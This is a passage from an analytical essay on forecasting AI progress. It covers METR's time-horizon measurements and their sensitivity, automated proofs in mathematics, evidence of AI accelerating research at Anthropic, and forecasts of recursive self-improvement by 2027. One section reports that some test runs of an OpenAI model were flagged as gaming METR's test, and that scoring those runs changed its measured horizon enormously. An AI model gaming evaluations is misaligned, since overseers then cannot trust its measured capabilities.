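The original and revised doubling times for the whole period agree partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. For the period since 2023, the revised doubling time is a fifth shorter than the original, although the models had not changed. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

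Two weeks before the revision, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she went higher in case progress had sped up. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after its predecessor. That was half of Cotra's figure, with ten months left in the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the best horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

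She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to show this. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, METR added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A week is well above Cotra's January forecast and well below her March one. Neither comparison is exact because the tasks changed after she made the forecasts, but extending the long trend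 gave too low a forecast, and extending the burst in February may have given one that was too high.

A doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth each year, while a doubling every seven months means a little over threefold. Growing from a horizon of one 40-hour week to one working year, or 2,000 hours, would take about 20 months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis, had already interpreted the January revision as tenfold annual growth and a sign that general AI might be about three years away. But it also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. This is plausible, because a developer can quickly multiply a small budget item but cannot keep doing so once it dominates the budget. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

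### How much of the trend comes from the method

Some critics suspect that the exponential growth partly reflects the choice of units. On METR's scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one day to two. Under the logistic formula, if an agent's odds of success on every task rise by a constant factor each year, its horizon also rises by a constant factor each year. One doubling of the horizon sounds less dramatic when described as a rise in the agent's success rate from 50% to 65% on the same tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims of exponential AI improvement are hard to interpret because no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature.

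That objection concerns how to describe the growth, which is too large for the fitting method to have created. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in the revised data and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes, about 90 times as long. In a March 2026 analysis, METR tried about ten other ways of turning Opus 4.6's results into a horizon, including simple averages that assume no particular curve, and the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, which could change the doubling time.

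The horizon of any single model is much less certain. When METR's analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted logistic curve, and without them it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the same model's horizon to about seven hours, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

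The human times are noisy too. METR's analyst estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set tend to be overestimates, which would inflate the best models' horizons. Leaving out failed human attempts would lower horizons, because a task that half the experts fail is harder than it looks from the successful times alone. ErnestScribbler found that counting those failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

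Scoring rules can change a model's measured time horizon more than any of this. METR checks for runs in which a model seems to have gamed the test. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting the flagged runs as failures gave the model a horizon of 11.3 hours, dropping them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three figures reliable.

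The choice of curve also affects what a horizon implies about longer tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and an agent must get every one right, as with the ten-token answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the chance of success then follows an exponential curve instead of a logistic one, so doubling the task's length squares that chance. An agent with a two-hour horizon would finish a quarter of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 35% and 23% on the logistic curve. This model might also explain why horizons grow so fast, since halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task an agent can complete.

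### Nine benchmarks in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examines whether software is unusual by applying the time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks. Each had public scores for many models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
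| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | None estimated |

METR did not find growth clearly slower than exponential in any domain it examined. This is better evidence that domains behave alike than a single software curve, but the domains still differed widely. Computer-use agents were about two years behind the leading group. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks, so poor tools may have held the agents back as much as poor reasoning. METR used a separate method for Tesla because the time between failures is already a natural measure for driving.

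METR suggested that even domains with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. An agent with a two-minute horizon needs about eight doublings to reach an eight-hour day. That would take less than three years at one doubling every four months, but 13 years at Tesla's rate. The forecast for a new domain therefore depends on which measured domain it resembles, and METR had too few domains with short horizons to know whether they would catch up or stagnate.

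The time-horizon measure does not work for every kind of task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this figure means little because a person can skip through a long recording and may need only two or three moments from it to answer a question. On a second video benchmark, METR compared a model's success with the length of only the relevant segments and still found almost no relationship. Price was also a poor guide to difficulty on a set of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

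For several benchmarks, METR had only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the logistic curve. METR assumed the average slope from its own software tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. The result is sensitive to that assumption. For example, if every task on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and a model scores 90%, METR's assumed slope gives a horizon of about two hours. If success falls twice as steeply with task length, the horizon is 36 minutes, and if it falls half as steeply, it is 27 hours. The slope would affect the estimate at any score except 50%.

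A wrong slope also distorts estimated growth. If the true slope is twice the assumed one, the imaginary model seems to gain two doublings for every real one. METR saw a milder version of this on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems for which it had detailed results: the shortcut gave faster growth than the full method. On METR's own tasks, the two methods usually agreed within 25%, so the shortcut is reasonable where the assumed slope is right.

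Some of the human times were informed guesses. For problems in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, METR divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. The benchmarks may also be skewed towards areas of fast progress, since researchers tend to build tests on which they expect models to improve soon. METR noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

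### Messy work and judgment

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can check, while employees often have to ask colleagues what they want. Agents in the original study did worse on the messier tasks, and in later work agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it observed that the best models could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, although much of that work is not especially skilled.

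The effect on forecasts depends on whether the gap between benchmark tasks and messy work stays the same size. If messy work always cuts an agent's horizon to a tenth, real work will follow the benchmark trend with a delay of about a year at the current doubling time. If horizons grow more slowly on messy work than on benchmarks, the delay will keep growing. METR said in 2025 that it did not know which was true.

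Growth may well be slower where results are hard to check, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply there. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress and found a recent acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

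For the November 2026 update, METR added two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays these results from MIT Technology Review, along with a comment from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. He welcomed the creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

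These results suggest that a one-week coding horizon does not imply a one-week horizon for research. They are weaker evidence about future progress. Models could produce zero useful designs whether they are far from good enough or just short of it, much as GPT-3's early arithmetic scores hid gradual improvement. METR would need a graded measure, repeated over several generations of models, to tell whether judgment is improving slowly or only started from a lower level.

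### Benchmark horizons and work inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work directly. He used data on how agents perform in research at OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, he put the best model's extrapolated horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These last two ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

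Naam took the larger number in each ratio from horizons that other forecasters had reconstructed from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, not from METR's measurements, so any error in converting the index to time horizons affects the ratio. The gap with OpenAI also quadruples between his two comparisons, which shows how much the ratio depends on which model supplies the benchmark figure.

The company figures measure something different again. Naam took OpenAI's from its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). An earlier report in the series, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company assesses its agents. An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out sessions with an unclear outcome. Task difficulty is an estimate of how long a person would take. Researchers can step in to help, and between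 January and July they did so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. METR's agents get no such help, so in this respect OpenAI's figures make agents look more capable than METR's do.

Other differences make the company's horizon look shorter. METR times newcomers, while an estimate for OpenAI's work may assume a researcher who already knows the project and would finish sooner. METR also removes tasks it finds to be broken, but researchers sometimes ask for things that cannot be done. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Impossible tasks, a problem critics raised with Naam, affect an 80% threshold far more than a 50% one.

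OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, ten times the 80% horizon implied by Naam's ratio. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is usually five times the 80% horizon. A comparison at 50% success would therefore probably show a gap that is about half as large but still wide.

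Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of real task that people can safely hand over to AI, and METR says the same about its own chart. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated. But a constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate, so it would push back the forecasts he criticises without refuting them.

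His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continued, it would undermine the inference from coding benchmarks to real research. But four months is a short period, and researchers change what they delegate. OpenAI reported in September that its staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If they also chose harder problems of any given length as the agents improved, success rates could stay flat while the agents became more useful. Testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks would help show whether the agents were improving slowly or being given harder problems. Anthropic's data might also help, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR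 found most informative.

### From long tasks to whole projects

Someone who expects general autonomy from coding horizons could answer that agents don't need a horizon of years. Cotra points out that people rarely treat a year of software work as one task. Dividing a small bug fix among several people isn't useful, but a team can split a month-long project into parts, and larger projects almost always require it. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan and assign the work while others carried it out, and together they could keep making progress on a project of any size.

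Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because projects benefit when everyone involved understands the larger purpose. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand that purpose might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do, so she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, though she is unsure how far it will go. Her argument applies best to projects whose parts a team can specify and test separately, which is also where METR's tasks are most representative.

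Even in software, faster coding has not brought a matching rise in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match either. Some of the extra activity may have been of little value, but a bottleneck elsewhere in the work could produce the same pattern. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing it and preparing it for users. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by 30%, and making it instantaneous would raise them by only 56% unless agents also sped up the other work.

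## Mathematics: from solved problems to automated AI research

Mathematics has fewer of the bottlenecks that hold back software releases. A correct proof needs no users or product decisions, so when AI gets better at proving things, new results follow directly. New theorems came so quickly in 2026 that Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Amodei about scaling, concluded in November that AI would soon automate AI research and then match the best experts in every field.

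### From unreliable addition to the Riemann hypothesis

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes rapid progress on increasingly hard math problems. *A beginning for mathematics*, by the mathematician Litt (2026), gives a similar account.

| Date | AI in mathematics |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Unreliable at adding four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Barely able to solve any problems from a high-school contest |
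| 2025 | Gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Earlier in 2026 | Open problems posed by Paul Erdős, some of which people may never have seriously tried |
| September 2026 | A Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids |
| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers |

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026).

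The fluid problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations. An OpenAI model proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth external force acts on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, reports that the proof ran to 166 pages and used at least $15 million of compute. It built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also worked on the problem, and Buckmaster's account of their role differs substantially from OpenAI's.

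On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The four-page announcement accompanied a proof of 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anthropic soon used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These milestones show how fast AI improved, but they don't form a scaling curve. Olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis have no common measure of difficulty, so there is no slope to extrapolate. Spending also changed between milestones, since no developer would spend $15 million on a single contest question.

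### Patel's argument

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The argument that changed his mind has four steps:

1. AI advanced quickly in mathematics because a computer can check the results.
2. A computer can check much of AI research too.
3. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
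4. Automated research will then pack so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

Patel assumes only that AI research will behave like mathematics, not that medicine or management will. He expects the systems that AI research produces to handle the other fields. He accepts that today's abilities are narrow. In a later discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that current models were worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not edit his videos.

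### What an automatic checker adds

In reinforcement learning, an automatic checker can grade millions of attempts without anyone reading them. Training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts, and the developer moves on to harder problems as the model improves.

This works only if the model occasionally succeeds, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance. Mathematics suits the method well because it has problems at every level of difficulty, from basic arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis.

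A checker is just as useful after training. A developer can run the model thousands of times on an open problem and keep the one attempt that passes. Without a checker, a person would have to find that attempt among thousands of plausible failures. Lean still cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the question people meant to ask, but mathematicians can inspect one statement far more easily than a proof with millions of lines.

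Progress within mathematics fits Patel's first premise. He concedes that AI has done best in the parts that are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples, and worse at developing new theories. But mathematics also has a huge written literature, and attempting a proof takes only computing time, so we cannot tell from its history how much of the progress is due to checking. Automatic checking evidently helps, but it does not guarantee quick progress. In METR's comparison of domains, agents that operate a computer through its screen had far shorter time horizons, even though a program can score their tasks too.

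### Proofs and the questions behind them

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics. In his essay *Mathematics is more than proof*, which Patel quotes, he accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry".

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a related worry among mathematicians, who have always valued proofs as a proxy for human understanding. The proxy becomes less useful when a machine can produce proofs without that understanding. A week after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, Aaronson thought probably nobody had yet read and understood the whole solution. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of a mathematician's deep insight into the subject, because people rarely managed it any other way. It is weaker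 evidence of insight in a system that can search on a scale no person could.

Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord finds missing, so that kind of success did not require them. He also thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about a conjecture mainly for the ideas it might lead to, whereas an AI company wants a training recipe that works and doesn't much mind if nobody can explain why. Working through thousands of small questions would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

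Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many people had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to process long sequences in parallel. On this view, persistent people could make many more discoveries in AI research by combining known ideas.

That is a fair reply to Ord about training recipes, but a weak one about expert work in general, where deciding what to ask can be most of the job. The Transformer example also relies on hindsight, because Douglas knows which of the ideas available in 2015 to combine. A researcher at the time would have had to pick that combination or test a great many others.

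### Experiments are harder to check than proofs

AI research differs most from mathematics in how hard it is to test many ideas. A failed proof wastes only the computing time spent on it, but testing a new training method may require a run lasting weeks, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Feedback can take years. Kaplan and colleagues gave advice on model size in 2020 that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected only in 2022.

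A reader, Cindy Wu, raised another difficulty with Patel. Before anyone can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures the goal and that a model cannot game, and she thinks this is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that the loss on held-out text is the basis of progress in pretraining, not merely a proxy for it. He also suggested other tests, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

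These are useful measures, but held-out loss is less decisive than Patel suggests. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of held-out text can change which training data looks better. This is a problem for Patel's argument because his own study with the Princeton student Jerry Han found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. These measures may therefore be least reliable for judging improvements in data, the kind that has mattered most.

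METR estimated in its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. A mathematician, by contrast, would have reason to reject a proof that Lean accepts only if it were ugly.

Patel argues more convincingly that an improvement found in one domain can spread to others. Researchers built the Transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for text prediction and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and those methods also spread. If an automated researcher's best ideas were equally general, it would not need a separate breakthrough for every profession. AI research is partly checkable, which makes its rapid automation plausible but does not show that it will happen on the same timetable as in mathematics.

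### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

Researchers can also check directly, without an analogy, whether AI research is getting faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They published their assessment on 5 November.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

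The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

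The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. Internal models' scores make a steady acceleration look much more likely, but outsiders cannot test those models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure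 how to read it.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz says its team had not expected much acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

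Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both estimates rest on data from one company. Google, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration in its research.

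A factor of two matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### From twofold progress to tenfold labour

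If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimated that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI progress depends on training compute and on better methods, which let a developer get more from the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup has to come from better methods. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, which implies that compute accounted for between a third and a half of the earlier progress.

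Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two are equally important:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour. Applying her steps to the range of accelerations that METR considered gives very different answers:

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up in finding better methods | Speed-up in labour |
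|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Allowing for further uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of about four to nine for a doubling. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, which is surprisingly close. But people judge their own productivity poorly, and the calculation squares any error in the estimated speed-up of research. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa had used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors were merging to argue that coding agents alone plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His argument supports a substantial effect, but a tenfold one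 is still a guess.

### The forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. This figure matches METR's central estimates if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Raising METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 to the same power gives 1.2 and 2.4.

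The team mainly forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish team member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of this happening before 2029. By November, every forecaster on the team thought it likely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

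| What the team extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups in labour that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's levels of research automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up for each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| The team's full model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

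The dates rely heavily on the same company's data, so they are not fully independent confirmation. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed. Even its most aggressive version had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. The team kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. This treated an uncertain estimate as a fact and made the date depend on unusual simulations. Someone who had thought such a speed-up very unlikely should also have considered that the estimate might be too high. The team could not firmly conclude why its model had been wrong.

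Such forecasts have been unstable. Kwa's simpler version of the AI Futures model, built in February, put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

These forecasts depend most on the assumption that faster progress on well-specified tasks means equally fast progress in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. They depend less on AI speeding up its own development, since the straight-line method leaves out any further acceleration and still reaches 2027. METR itself called the link between its benchmark results and wider ability uncertain. In the typical simulation behind the February date, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Public models' poor results on the judgment tests of Kinniment and colleagues make that doubtful, though the unreleased models might do better. If research taste is improving more slowly than benchmark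 scores, the forecast dates are too early even if METR's twofold estimate is correct.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

AI can reach expert level in every field by 2030 only if an automated AI researcher is built and research then keeps accelerating for long enough. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, discussed this on 27 November with Kokotajlo and with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who had helped to correct the Chinchilla formula.

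Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that such a feedback loop would produce superintelligence within three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects rapid progress, and predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Each improvement helps the AI find the next one faster, and the loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give high odds that the loop would run for many orders of magnitude before fading.

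A calculation shows why informed people can disagree so widely. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard to find. If research depends only on labour, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. In Cotra's model, where experiment compute matters as much as labour, twice the labour produces only 1.41 times as much research. Each doubling then takes 6% longer than the last, so the acceleration fades. Which case applies depends partly on whether better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, which would make acceleration more likely.

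According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A year without a bottleneck would also be compatible with Erdil's view, because AI could keep speeding up AI research for a while and that feedback loop could still fade long before it reached every profession.

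Data may be the harder limit. The Transformer spread to new domains because developers had text and images to train it on, and translation still works poorly for languages with little text. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to overcome this by inventing systems that learn from little experience, as people do. If they succeed, Patel's last step becomes much more plausible. Otherwise, even an excellent automated AI researcher would have to wait for someone to record what experienced nurses and managers do.

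## Do abilities in different domains rise together?

Patel expects progress in AI research to bring progress in every other field. Most broad claims drawn from a single curve rely on a similar assumption. Researchers can test it because hundreds of language models have scores on the same benchmarks. If models that do better at mathematics usually do better at law and programming too, a single underlying ability might be the cause. But the same pattern would appear if developers worked on every domain at once.

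### Measuring a common factor

Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general ability lay behind the scores. To look for such an ability in language models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two benchmarks rise together in a perfectly straight line, and a correlation near 0 means that scores on one are of little use for predicting scores on the other.

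Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced these correlations. Principal component analysis, a simpler relative, finds the weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, that average captures

share of variation = (1 + (k − 1)·r) / k

The first principal component explains 8% of the variation in scores on twelve unrelated tests, and 77% if the tests all correlate with each other at 0.75. People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.5, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

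Both methods work from differences between models, so neither can detect a weakness that all models share, as when every model scores zero on a test.

### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three abilities: comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which suggests that training can improve one ability while harming another. But 29 models are few for such an analysis, and the three abilities fitted the scores poorly.

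Studies of more models have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found positive correlations among all twelve of their tests, averaging 0.73. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a dominant component in base models, which have had only pretraining. Four works from 2026 have similar findings: Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

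| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *Quantifying construct validity* | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

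The percentages depend on which tests are used, since five similar tests will have more in common than 27 varied ones. They also depend on which models are tested. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes much of the disagreement over the number of factors to changes in which systems researchers tested.

The common factor helps fill in missing scores. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using a formula they had fitted only to weaker models. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. A simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three separate factors raised this to 81%, though the average did better under some prediction methods. Models therefore rank in mostly the same order on tests of office work as on tests of science and programming.

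### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which supplied the growth rates of 6 and 14 points a year given earlier, assumes a single scale from the start. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(C − D)))

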